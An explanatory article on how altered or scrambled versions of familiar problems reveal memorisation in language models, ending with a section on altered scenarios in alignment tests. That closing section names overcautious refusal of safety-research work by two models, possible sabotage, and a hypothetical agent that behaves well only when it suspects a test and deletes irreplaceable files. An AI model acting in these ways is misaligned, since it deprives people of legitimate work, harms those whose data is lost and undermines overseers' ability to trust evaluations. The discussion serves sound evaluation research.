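These patterns were useful for the models to learn. A sentence that links a writer to something unspecified could be about a birthplace, an occupation or a native language, and only the pattern showed which one Shaib and colleagues wanted. In ordinary text the subject is usually explicit, so such a cue is less useful to a model trained on it.

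Larger models also depended less on an exact pattern. When a paraphrase changed the structure of the sentence but kept its meaning, the 1-billion-parameter model completed 53% of the facts, the 7-billion-parameter model 75%, and the 13-billion-parameter model 84%.

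## Familiar problems with a changed answer

An answer-changing edit alters a fact or a rule in a familiar problem so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. The problem still looks familiar, whereas renaming or paraphrasing changes how it looks but not its answer. For example, if a teacher changes 7 × 8 to 7 × 9 and a pupil writes 56, the teacher can be fairly sure that the pupil recalled 7 × 8 instead of multiplying.

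Giving the old answer to an edited problem is stronger evidence of recall than a lower score. A score can fall for many reasons, while recalling a memorized solution should produce one specific wrong answer. Suppose a solver gets 60 edited problems wrong, and an unrelated mistake happens to match the old answer one time in 50. About one match would then be normal, and nine would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 tests. This reasoning works only for problems with many possible answers. If the only answers are yes and no, and the edit turns one into the other, every mistake matches the old answer, including mistakes made by blind guessing.

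### One problem, three answers

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an American school competition. Ten people sit around a table, and a random draw picks three of them as presenters. The solver has to work out how likely it is that these three had seats next to one another. There are 120 ways to choose three people from ten, and in 10 of these the three sit in consecutive seats, so the answer is 10/120, or 1/12.

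In the edited version, the three present in a specific order, and the question is now the probability that the first presenter was sitting next to the second, and the second next to the third. The second presenter can be anyone. The first must be one of that person's two neighbours (probability 2/9), and the third must be the other neighbour (probability 1/8), so the answer is 2/9 × 1/8 = 1/36.

| Answer | How a solver could reach it | Type of answer |
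|---|---|---|
| 1/36 | Takes the order into account | Correct |
| 1/12 | Solves the original problem | Remembered |
| 4/81 | Multiplies 2/9 by 2/9, forgetting that the same neighbour can't present twice | Unrelated error |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, sometimes answered 1/12. Those solutions correctly had all three people sitting together but missed that the one in the middle must present second. The model answered correctly in half of 20 attempts, and Huang and colleagues attribute 30% of its mistakes to memorization. Even an answer of 1/12 doesn't prove memorization, because a solver unfamiliar with the original problem could make the same mistake. A tester can check this by giving the edited problem to a model that was not trained on the original and counting how often it answers 1/12.

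### How often the old answer appears

The problem comes from MATH, a widely used collection of competition problems. Huang and colleagues took 279 of the hardest and had 12 doctoral students write a simple edit and a hard edit of each. Both edits stay close to the original wording but change the answer. The original method still works after the simple edit, which usually changes a number, but it fails after the hard edit, so the solver has to notice this and find another method.

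The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved, for four of the 18 models. The last column counts how often a model got a hard edit wrong by giving the correct answer to the original problem.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit | Old answers among the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 | 9 of 60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 | 10 of 61 |
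| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 | 14 of 169 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 | 13 of 171 |

All 18 models did worse on the hard edits, but this is weak evidence of memorization because the annotators made those problems require more advanced mathematics. Errors that repeat the original problem's answer are more informative. Across all models, they made up 6.5% of errors on hard edits and 4.5% on simple ones. The share was about 15% for o1-mini because it made far fewer mistakes of other kinds. It gave the old answer on 3% of the problems, compared with 6% for the weaker GPT-4 Turbo, so its higher share doesn't show that stronger models recall more.

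Counting old answers misses some kinds of recall. A solver can apply the old method to the new problem and get a new wrong answer, or it can answer the old question. One original problem asked for all values of n satisfying an equation, and the edited version changed the equation and asked only for the smallest value. o1-mini correctly found 10 and 13, but sometimes gave both instead of only 10. After reading 20 wrong solutions, Huang and colleagues estimated that memorization caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. With so few solutions, the true figure for o1-mini could be from about 19% to 64%.

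The clearest sign of memorized answers came from a small model, MetaMath-13B. MATH has a training set, which developers may use, and a test set, which they should keep out of training. MetaMath-13B solved 32% of the original problems from the training set but 5% of those from the test set. After simple edits, it solved 7% of the training problems and 8% of the test problems. Its score on the test problems did not fall, which suggests that the edits had not made the problems harder.

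Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution into the prompt, which gave each model a solution it could misapply. On the hard edits, o1-mini failed 24 problems that it had solved without the example, and solved 24 that it had failed. They think the example misled the model in the cases it failed. But a model's answers vary from one run to the next, and the example did no harm on balance, since o1-mini scored slightly higher with the original in the prompt (78.5%) than with a random problem from the same branch of mathematics (76.0%).

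### Altered riddles

Chatbot users often post screenshots of models failing altered riddles. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) turns such failures into a test, with 25 well-known puzzles and 149 altered versions. It tested eleven models, including the leading ones of spring 2025. The best models solved nearly all the originals. On the altered versions, OpenAI's o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. The five open models scored between 22% and 50%.

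In one old riddle, a condemned man must choose between a room full of fire, a room full of gunmen and a room full of lions that have not eaten for three years. He should choose the lions, because they have starved to death. In the altered version, the lions have gone only three days without food and the fire is in a fireplace. GPT, Gemini and Claude models still chose the lions, and explained that the animals would be dead or too weak to attack. The choice is weak evidence of recall, because a model could pick one of three rooms by chance. The explanation is much better evidence, because it makes sense only in the original riddle, as three days without food doesn't kill a lion.

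Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also looked for the point where the reasoning goes wrong. They took 50 solutions by the open models and sorted each step into one of five classes:

- a correct conclusion from a correct premise;
- a wrong conclusion from a correct premise;
- a wrong conclusion from a wrong premise;
- a correct conclusion from a wrong premise;
- a restatement with no new conclusion.

About half the steps were sound, and between 25% and 35% reached a wrong conclusion. These figures come from an automatic judge that agreed with human judges 71% of the time. None of the classes records whether the final answer was the original puzzle's answer. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues name recall and needlessly elaborate reasoning as the two main causes of failure, but their error rates do not separate errors caused by recall from other mistakes.

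### Pairing an edit with a paraphrase

An answer-changing edit is more informative when the solver is also tested on a paraphrase of the original problem. A solver that recognises only the exact wording should fail on the paraphrase. One that recognises the story in any wording should solve the paraphrase but give the old answer after the edit. A solver that works out the answer should get both right.

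Liu, Zhao and colleagues used this pairing in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (January 2026). They had found that three open models could often solve school maths problems, in eleven languages, without writing any reasoning. To test whether the models had computed the answers internally or memorized them, the researchers took the problems that each model had solved this way at least once in ten attempts. They changed one number in each problem and checked whether the old answer appeared in ten new attempts.

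In English, the largest model gave the old answer to 32% of the edited problems when it had to answer at once, and to 20% when it could reason first. It solved 81% of the paraphrases without reasoning and 99% with it. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models memorized some answers but worked out most of them.

The true rate of recall is probably lower than these figures suggest. About 10% of the edits accidentally left the answer unchanged, and a mistake could produce the old answer by chance in any of the ten attempts. If unrelated mistakes did so in 1% of attempts, the old answer would appear at least once on 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%, of the problems. These two effects could account for most of the 20%. To explain the 32% in the same way, unrelated mistakes would have to produce the old answer in almost 3% of attempts, which is possible because a model that answers immediately makes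 more mistakes.

These models had at most 32 billion parameters. There appear to be no published results of this kind for the leading models of 2026, which probably fail less often than the older models did. o3 already solved twice as many altered riddles as GPT-4o, and models in the multilingual experiment gave the old answer less often when they wrote out their reasoning.

### Changing the rules

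A tester can change a rule that applies to all the problems instead of editing them one by one. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) did this for 11 tasks, testing GPT-4 and three other models of the time.

One task was addition in other number bases. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, and a column carries at nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 35, the solver first adds 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so it writes 3, carries 1 and gets 63. The base-10 answer is 62, and a solver that uses the right base but forgets the carry gets 53.

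When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, it added two-digit numbers correctly 98% of the time in base 10, 74% in base 16, 60% in base 8, 57% in base 11 and 39% in base 9. Bases 9 and 11 are closest to base 10, but GPT-4 had probably seen more examples of bases 8 and 16 because programmers use them more. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy rose to between 87% and 89% in bases 9, 11 and 16, so it could learn most of what it needed from a few demonstrations. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many of the errors came from using base 10.

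In another task, the knights and bishops in chess swapped starting squares, and the model had to judge whether a four-move opening was legal. A knight can't go to f3 on the first move, for example, because it now starts on f1 instead of g1. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 88% with the standard setup to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Because the only answers are legal and illegal, a mistake could come from applying the old rules or from guessing.

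A changed rule can also make a task easier. Li and colleagues asked OLMo 2 to capitalize book titles, first in the usual way and then with the capital on the last word. When the model answered directly, its accuracy fell from 87.5% under the usual rule to 47.8% under the new one, as expected if it had memorized many titles. When it wrote out its steps, accuracy rose from 26.7% to 53.1%. Step-by-step reasoning had disrupted its recall of the familiar titles, which lowered its accuracy under the usual rule.

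### A memorization score

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses small edits to calculate a memorization score for puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. If Ann says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that they are both knights, then Ann must be a knight and Ben a knave. If Ben instead says that at least one of them is a knave, the roles reverse, and the remembered answer is wrong about both people.

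The score combines accuracy with consistency, the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after an edit:

memorization score = accuracy × (1 − consistency) = (puzzles solved − puzzles still solved after the edit) / all puzzles.

Suppose that early in training a model solves 40 of its 100 practice puzzles and still solves 10 of those 40 after an edit. Its score is 0.4 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.30. Later it solves all 100 and still solves 50 of them after an edit, so its score is 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.50. The score rises even though the model now solves five times as many edited puzzles.

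Something similar happened when Xie and colleagues trained models on such puzzles, and memorization and abstract competence grew together. Llama 3 8B's memorization score rose, but it failed a smaller share of its solved puzzles once they were edited. Training on answers alone also improved performance on new puzzles. After training on 10,000 examples, GPT-4o mini went from solving almost no eight-person puzzles to solving 52% of new ones.

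The score counts every failure after an edit as memorization, whether the model gave the old answer or made a careless mistake. A fairer measure is the difference between the scores on practised and new puzzles, because careless mistakes affect both. The scores were generally higher on practised puzzles, which points to memorization.

Reversing the roles, so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth, reduced accuracy to almost zero. Xie and colleagues suspect that the models kept associating knights with honesty. If so, this is another failure to apply the stated rule, but one caused by the usual meaning of a word rather than a memorized puzzle.

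### When the solver suspects a typing error

A solver may give the original riddle's answer because it reasonably assumes that the tester made a mistake. In one riddle, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle and each picks a direction at random, so the probability of a collision is 3/4. In the altered version, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction". The expected answer is 0, because ants all walking clockwise can't collide head-on. One model wrote that it was reading the phrase as "randomly pick a direction" and answered 3/4. Many people would do the same, since nobody can pick at random from a single option.

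The tester can rule out this charitable reading by stating that every ant walks clockwise, unlike in the well-known puzzle, and asking the solver to describe how the ants move before it gives the probability. If the solver repeats the new condition and still answers 3/4, it has not assumed a typing error. If it describes ants choosing at random, it has misread the puzzle or ignored the change. Announcing the change also makes it easier to spot, so testing whether a solver notices changes unaided requires an unannounced version as well.

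Wu and colleagues stated their new rules in the prompt and used easier questions to check that the models had understood them. GPT-4 always gave the correct new starting squares for the knights and bishops, so its poor judgement of openings didn't come from missing the change. In base 9, it named the next number correctly 90% of the time. An early Claude model did so only 47.5% of the time, so it may have failed at base-9 addition because it hadn't understood the notation.

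Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried something similar with their riddles. They told models to read the puzzle twice, list the given facts and not assume a standard interpretation. The open models' scores rose by 5 to 10 percentage points, but the best of them still reached only 56%. Some of the failures may have occurred because models charitably read the altered riddles as the standard versions, but the prompt's many other instructions could also have contributed to the gain.

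### Recall alongside competence

A solver that gives the old answer may still be able to work out the new one. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on four-digit addition, with wrong answers for 5% of the sums in the training data. One was 3012 + 2473 = 7143 (the correct total is 5485). The networks memorized the wrong answers and still added new numbers almost perfectly.

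The researchers then decoded an intermediate layer of a network as it processed one of these memorized sums. They could read the correct first digit about half the time and the memorized one about a tenth of the time. By the final layer, the memorized digit had almost completely replaced the correct one. The network had apparently started computing the correct answer before it gave the wrong one. It had only four layers, so large language models may work differently.

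People also apply familiar solutions where they no longer fit. In the 1940s, the psychologist Abraham Luchins had people measure amounts of water with three jars. One method solved all the practice problems: fill the second jar, then pour off the first jar's amount once and the third jar's twice. Many people kept using this method when a shorter one would do. To get 20 units from jars of 23, 49 and 3, they worked out 49 − 23 − 3 − 3, although 23 − 3 gives the same result. Some then got stuck on a problem that only the shorter method could solve. Similarly, Saariluoma's chess players preferred a long but familiar checkmate to a short and unusual one.

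Wu and colleagues expect that people can adapt to changed rules given enough time, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues write that people do better than models on altered riddles. Neither group reports human scores, so it is unclear whether models give the old answer more often than people do.

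## Other reasons a scrambled score can fall

Researchers have several times taken lower scores on an altered test as a sign that language models lack abstract competence, and critics have then pointed to another cause. These disputes are about whether a competent solver would find the familiar and altered versions equally hard.

Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone can do, from performance, what they do on a particular test. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when they hear its name, well before they can say the word. A vocabulary test that required them to speak would miss what they know, because speaking is an auxiliary demand.

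Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured how such demands affected 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One comparison was between requiring a model to write out an answer and requiring it only to give the correct answer a higher probability than the alternatives. Models generally did worse under the more demanding method, and in three of the four areas tested, the gap was reliably larger for smaller models.

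That result weakens comparisons between models. Subtracting one model's drop in score from another's removes the effect of the scrambled test's extra difficulty only if that difficulty is the same for both. If an auxiliary demand hurts weaker models more, the weaker model will lose more points even when neither has memorized anything.

### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave GPT-3 analogy problems made of letters. For example, if abcd changes to abce, what should ijkl change to? Most people answer ijkm. GPT-3 outscored the average of 57 students on most problem types, and Webb and colleagues concluded that it could reason by analogy without having been trained to.

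Because the ordinary alphabet appeared many times in GPT-3's training data, Hodel and West, in *Response* (2023), put the letters in a random order and included the new alphabet in the prompt. The new alphabet contains the runs qahvgm and kwbfzt. If qahv changes to qahm, then kwbf should change to kwbt, because the last letter moves forward two places in each case. GPT-3 did much worse than people on nearly all of these problems.

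Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger comparison. They made 28 alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, and others made of symbols. They gave problems to 263 people and to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' scores dropped sharply, especially with symbols. On average across all the alphabets, people solved 75% of these problems, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%.

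Lewis and Mitchell also checked whether the models understood the new alphabets by asking them for the letter before or after a given one. GPT-4 was right at least 97% of the time, so it could find a neighbouring letter when that was the whole task.

### Counting with code

In their reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), Webb and colleagues attributed the lower scores to an auxiliary demand. They argued that a solver has to convert each letter into its position in the new alphabet, and that language models are bad at counting. They tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, which it typically used to look up the positions.

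Without code, GPT-4 did worse than people. With code, it solved 40 of 60 problems in which the letters were one place apart and 30 of 60 in which they were two places apart, scores that did not differ reliably from those of about 200 people. It did equally well with a new, unpublished alphabet, so it had not simply memorized the problems.

Lewis and Mitchell reject this explanation. They argue that a solver can see which letter comes next without knowing that b is the sixth letter of the scrambled alphabet, and that these alphabets were meant to test exactly that understanding of "next" and "previous".

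The experiment with code doesn't settle whether GPT-4's difficulty was with counting. GPT-4 usually reasoned in writing when it had code, whereas without code it had to give only its answer, and the written reasoning could have raised its score by itself. One pattern of errors does favour the counting explanation. When GPT-4 had to extend a sequence by skipping a letter, it got nine of ten problems wrong, each time wrongly assuming that the letters were adjacent instead of using code to measure the gap.

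Some of GPT-4's other errors were not clearly wrong, because they followed a different rule that also fit the example. Suppose xklyw changes to xylkw in an alphabet that begins xylkw, and the task is to change hrqaj in the same way. The intended rule is to sort the letters, which gives jrqah. But swapping the second and fourth letters also turns xklyw into xylkw, and that rule gives haqrj. Webb and colleagues found that 23 of GPT-4's 50 errors followed a valid alternative rule of this kind. In Lewis and Mitchell's data, so did 39% of people's errors.

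Counting also can't explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results. They used grids of digits in which the solver must work out the pattern and fill in one empty cell. The table shows the percentage of grids solved when the empty cell was in the last position, when it was in a random position, and when symbols replaced the digits.

| Solver | Last cell empty | Random cell empty | Symbols for digits |
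|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5 | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 48.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 47.7 | 79.2 |

Using symbols made almost no difference, but moving the empty cell lowered both models' scores by about 33 points. GPT-4 could locate the empty cell in all nine positions of a sample grid. A defender could still argue that moving the cell adds a different auxiliary demand, because a model can fill the last cell by continuing the text, as it does in training, but has to use what comes both before and after any other cell to fill it. This explanation is plausible, but nobody in the dispute tested it.

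Newer models can solve the scrambled-alphabet problems. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five models 1,200 problems each in Hodel and West's alphabet, and report no use of code. The table shows the percentage solved.

| Model | Letters one place apart | Letters two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2 | 97.3 |
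| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

People scored 51.5% on the problems with letters two places apart. GPT-5.4 did these tasks almost perfectly, though the alphabet has been public since 2023 and might have been in its training data. The low scores are harder to interpret. Three of the models did worst at repairing a sequence with one wrong letter, and Qwen3.8-27B solved only 3% of these repair problems when the letters were two places apart. GPT-4's errors also followed a valid alternative rule most often on this task. Long and colleagues accepted only the intended answer, so we can't tell from their scores whether a model followed a different rule or failed to find one.

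### Puzzles that are too long or impossible

The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) concerned longer problems rather than unfamiliar ones. The paper tested models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

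Models such as o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalize. They also found that the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles neared that size, although they had plenty of room to write more.

A solver that understands a puzzle perfectly can still score lower on a larger version of it. The Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. If a solver gets each move right 99.9% of the time, regardless of the number of disks, and never corrects an error, it will complete the 127 moves for 7 disks 88% of the time, the 1,023 moves for 10 disks 36% of the time, and the 4,095 moves for 12 disks less than 2% of the time.

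The largest puzzles also require more output than some models can produce. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write at most about 64,000 tokens, which for 15 disks leaves fewer than two tokens per move, too few to name a disk and two pegs. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a preliminary test that avoided the limit by asking for a program that prints the moves. Several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, very reliably wrote a correct program for 15 disks in under 5,000 tokens.

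This removes the auxiliary demand but restores familiar structure. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model may have memorized the program. The result therefore shows that the models could produce the method but doesn't show whether they could work it out themselves.

Output limits also can't explain failures on puzzles that fit comfortably within them. Shojaee and colleagues report that giving models the algorithm did not help them. This suggests that the models struggled to carry out a long procedure accurately rather than to discover it. Whether that counts as a failure of reasoning depends on what the test is meant to measure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes the suggestion that models shorten their reasoning because they recognise they can't finish.

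River Crossing, another of the four puzzles, included items that nobody could solve. Pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat for k people and N pairs, a solution exists only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three whenever there were more than three pairs, so every puzzle with six or more pairs was impossible. Failures on those puzzles give no information about the models, but failures with five pairs or fewer still count.

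An exhaustive search would have revealed the problem. With six pairs, each of the 12 people and the boat can be on either bank, so there are only 2¹³ = 8,192 arrangements to check.

### How large a fall chance can produce

Other disputes are about whether scores fell at all. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) reported in *GSM-Symbolic* that models scored lower when the names and numbers in 100 school maths problems were changed. But a model that solves 80% of such problems on average will often score from 72 to 88 on a set of 100, so a difference of a few points may be due to chance.

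*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 ICLR blog post, checked the reported figures for all 25 models. Only three did significantly worse on the changed problems, and one did significantly better. At the usual significance threshold, 25 such tests would produce about one false alarm. Pooling the results of seven models, one from each family, gave weak evidence of a general fall.

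The other 21 models may also have been affected, because a test with only 100 original problems could easily miss a fall of five points. A more sensitive method compares each changed problem with its own original, so that differences in difficulty between problems don't hide the effect. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, used this method on 20 open models and found a significant change in eight.

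Even a real fall in score can come from harder arithmetic. In one original problem, a child has 62 toys, but the template for the new versions chooses a total between 100 and 500. The ICLR Blogposts analysis estimated how often two models would get all three calculations in that problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the larger numbers lowered the estimate from 86.6% to 82.1%, a drop of 4.5 points, compared with a drop of 5.9 points in its score on the whole test. For Llama 3 8B, the estimate fell by only 0.8 points.

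The way each model encodes numbers may contribute to that difference. Phi's tokenizer makes every digit a separate token, whereas Llama's groups up to three digits into one. Changing 62 to 450 therefore adds a token for Phi but not for Llama.

Długosz and colleagues found that numbers were larger across the full set, which is better evidence than one template that the whole test had become harder. They tested eight models, all small by today's standards, and when they accounted for the larger numbers, the change in score was no longer significant for four of them. Phi-2's fall disappeared when it could write code to do the calculations, which points to weak arithmetic. For two others, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, they found no explanation except patterns learned in training. So the original interpretation may be right for some models, but it doesn't hold for all 25.

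### Extra facts that may not be irrelevant

Scores fell much more when Mirzadeh and colleagues added an irrelevant clause to each problem. The ICLR Blogposts analysis found that these falls were significant for every model, so statistical noise can't explain them. But a solver can reasonably assume that any fact included in a problem is relevant, and this may have caused the falls.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, an experiment from March 2026, tested this idea. The original problems with added clauses were never released, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones. GPT-5.5 then checked whether the added clauses could affect the answer, and only 117 of 945 problems passed. In one rejected clause, a later review changed three of a basketball player's baskets from three-pointers to two-pointers, which could well change the total.

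On the unsorted problems, GPT-4o's score fell by about as much as in the original experiment. On the 117 problems that passed, the scores of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell by between 0 and 2 points, too little to distinguish from chance. GPT-4o was the version available when the original results appeared, so progress since then can't explain its better score.

The sorting may have helped produce this result. A language model chose which clauses were truly irrelevant, so it may have rejected the ones most likely to mislead language models. When Claude Opus 4.6 did the sorting instead, it kept 36% of the problems rather than 12%, but the falls in score were still indistinguishable from zero. Asking people to solve the problems would be a better check, because a clause that misleads models is fair to include if nearly everyone ignores it.

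### People as reference solvers

People also reason less well about unfamiliar or implausible material, which psychologists call a content effect. The argument "all cats are animals and some animals are black, so some cats are black" sounds convincing, but it has the same form as "all cats are animals and some animals are dogs, so some cats are dogs". Both are invalid, and people are much more likely to notice this in the second.

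*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) tested people and several language models on three kinds of logic problem. On arguments like those about cats, people and all the models were more accurate when the correct answer was also the believable one. Neither group showed a reliable effect of believability on easier inferences, which almost everyone got right.

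The hardest problem was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. To check the rule, the solver must turn over D and 7, but most people choose D and 3. They do better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". In Lampinen and colleagues' experiment, people did no better than chance overall. The slowest 15% of people beat chance, but only with realistic rules. Large models generally did better than people, and they too did best with realistic rules.

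A model that loses points on unfamiliar material may be no worse at abstract reasoning than a person. Requiring its score to stay exactly the same holds it to a standard that people don't meet.

People lose familiar patterns too, so a fall in their scores reflects more than extra difficulty. Subtracting their fall from the model's shows how much more the model depends on such patterns than people do, but only if the extra difficulty is the same for both. It may differ, since finding a letter's position in a printed list is easy for a person but was hard for GPT-4.

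Human scores are most useful as a reference when they don't fall at all, as on Lewis and Mitchell's simplest problems, or when they move in the opposite direction to the models' scores. For example, Shojaee and colleagues report that people did better on the 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 problems, while the models tested did worse. The newer problems were therefore probably not harder, and the models may have done better on the older ones because they had seen them in training.

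The human baseline also depends on who is tested. Lewis and Mitchell's online participants did better than Webb and colleagues' students on the same simple analogies. A tester who compares a model with careless or hurried people will set the standard too low.

### A check for each cause

The disputes involve five causes other than a lack of abstract competence. A tester can check for each of them separately.

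| Cause | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary demand | Finding positions in a new alphabet | Test the extra skill alone, then provide help with it in both versions |
| Input encoding | Numbers split into more tokens | Present the same items in another format, and ask the solver to copy or describe them |
| Unsolvable or ambiguous items | River Crossing with six pairs; sorting or swapping letters | Run a program that searches for solutions, have several people answer independently, and accept every valid answer |
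| Longer computation | Thousands of moves in the Tower of Hanoi | Match the number of steps in both versions, count answers that reach the length limit, and record where the first error occurs |
| Sampling noise | A fall of a few points on 100 problems | Repeat the test, compare each item with its own original, and report a range for the difference |

Help with an auxiliary demand has to be available in both versions of the test. If code raises a model's score by 20 points with both the scrambled and the ordinary alphabet, the lack of code doesn't explain the gap between the two scores. Webb and colleagues gave GPT-4 code only for scrambled alphabets, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gap it closed.

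### Explanation or excuse

Critics worry that such explanations can excuse any failure. A defender can say that a model can't count if it fails with a scrambled alphabet, can't fill gaps if it fails when an empty cell moves, and ran out of room if it fails on a long puzzle. Hu and Frank acknowledge that psychology has no precise definition of a task demand, so a defender can always propose another. Lewis and Mitchell add that a skill the defender treats as separate may be part of the ability being tested. They believe this is true of understanding "next" in an unfamiliar order.

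Defenders reply that it is just as easy to wrongly conclude that a model lacks a competence. No test measures a competence directly, and a model missing one skill that a test requires can fail even if it has the competence being tested. Webb and colleagues point out that abilities found together in people may not occur together in a model, so a model's poor counting is little evidence of how well it draws analogies.

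The two positions make different predictions if the defender names the demand in advance and someone measures it separately. Suppose a model solves a share s of the familiar problems and meets the extra demand a share q of the time. If the demand is the only obstacle and failures are independent,

expected score on the scrambled version = s × q.

A model with s = 0.90 and q = 0.95 should score about 86%. If it scores 50%, the demand accounts for about 4 points of the fall, leaving about 36 unexplained. Lewis and Mitchell's check on neighbouring letters provides similar evidence, because GPT-4 almost always passed it but still failed many of the analogies.

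The prediction can be too high because doing two things at once may be harder than doing each separately. Długosz and colleagues saw signs of this in Llama 3 8B, which often gave no answer when it had to solve a maths problem and follow an unfamiliar format at the same time. To allow for this, a tester can measure q when the extra demand is paired with an unrelated task of similar length.

Testers can also remove the demand, as long as the help doesn't supply the solution. For the alphabet dispute, a tester could give the same model ordinary and scrambled alphabets, with and without a tool that only reports a letter's position, and allow the same amount of written reasoning each time. The tool should close most of the gap between ordinary and scrambled scores if counting is the obstacle, but most of the gap should remain if the model lacks an abstract idea of what "next" means.

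## Scrambled scenarios in alignment tests

Alignment tests measure how a model behaves when it has a chance to act badly, not what it is able to do. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as people intend, including staying within the limits they set. A typical test gives the model a task in an invented situation where it could do harm, and counts how often it does. If the situation resembles a published one, the model may behave well because it recognises the story and remembers the expected ending.

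Scrambling such a situation is harder than scrambling a puzzle. Stockfish can evaluate a move in any legal chess position, but no program can certify how an assistant should treat a colleague's files. People have to decide that, and they sometimes disagree. The tester also has to preserve the facts that bear on the right action, which are less definite than the rules of a game. Those facts are who could be harmed, whether the harm can be undone, who has agreed to it, and what the model has permission to do.

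### Three changes to one scenario

Suppose an AI agent looks after a dental practice's computers. The manager asks it to free up disk space by this evening. The only folder large enough holds a dentist's X-rays, and there is no other copy. A well-behaved agent leaves the folder alone and asks the manager what to do.

A tester can change this scenario in three ways.

| Change | New version | Expected behaviour |
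|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the surface | A law firm's computer holds the only copy of some scanned contracts | The agent still asks |
| Change a morally relevant fact | The X-rays are also in an archive, and the dentist wants the old folder deleted | The agent deletes the folder |
| Remove signs of testing | "Acme Dental" gets an ordinary name, and the usual clutter of files fills its nearly empty computer | The agent still asks |

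Rewriting the surface and removing signs of testing are meant to leave the task unchanged. The altered fact makes the previously right behaviour wrong, just as an edit to a puzzle can change its answer.

Even the simple rewrite could change the stakes. Losing X-rays might harm a patient, while losing contracts might make a client lose a lawsuit, and some people would think one of these much worse than the other. Using holiday photographs instead would clearly lower the stakes. More than one action is also acceptable. The agent could compress the files instead of asking, but moving them to a public website would free space too and expose the patients' records. The tester therefore needs a list of acceptable actions for each version, agreed by people who haven't seen what the model did.

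The next table shows why one change is not enough. It gives the behaviour of four imaginary agents that all ask the manager in the original scenario.

| Agent | Surface rewritten | Fact changed | Signs of testing removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs the facts | Asks | Deletes | Asks |
| Remembers the X-ray story | Deletes the contracts | Asks | Asks |
| Never deletes anything | Asks | Asks | Asks |
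| Behaves well only if it suspects a test | Asks | Deletes | Deletes the only copy |

An agent that never deletes anything looks safe until the tester changes the fact that made deletion wrong. Real tests face a similar problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. It found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, frequently refused to engage with the work. A model that refuses a task has no chance to sabotage it, so the absence of sabotage is weaker evidence of good intentions than it would be if the model had done the work.

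### Right answers and right reasons

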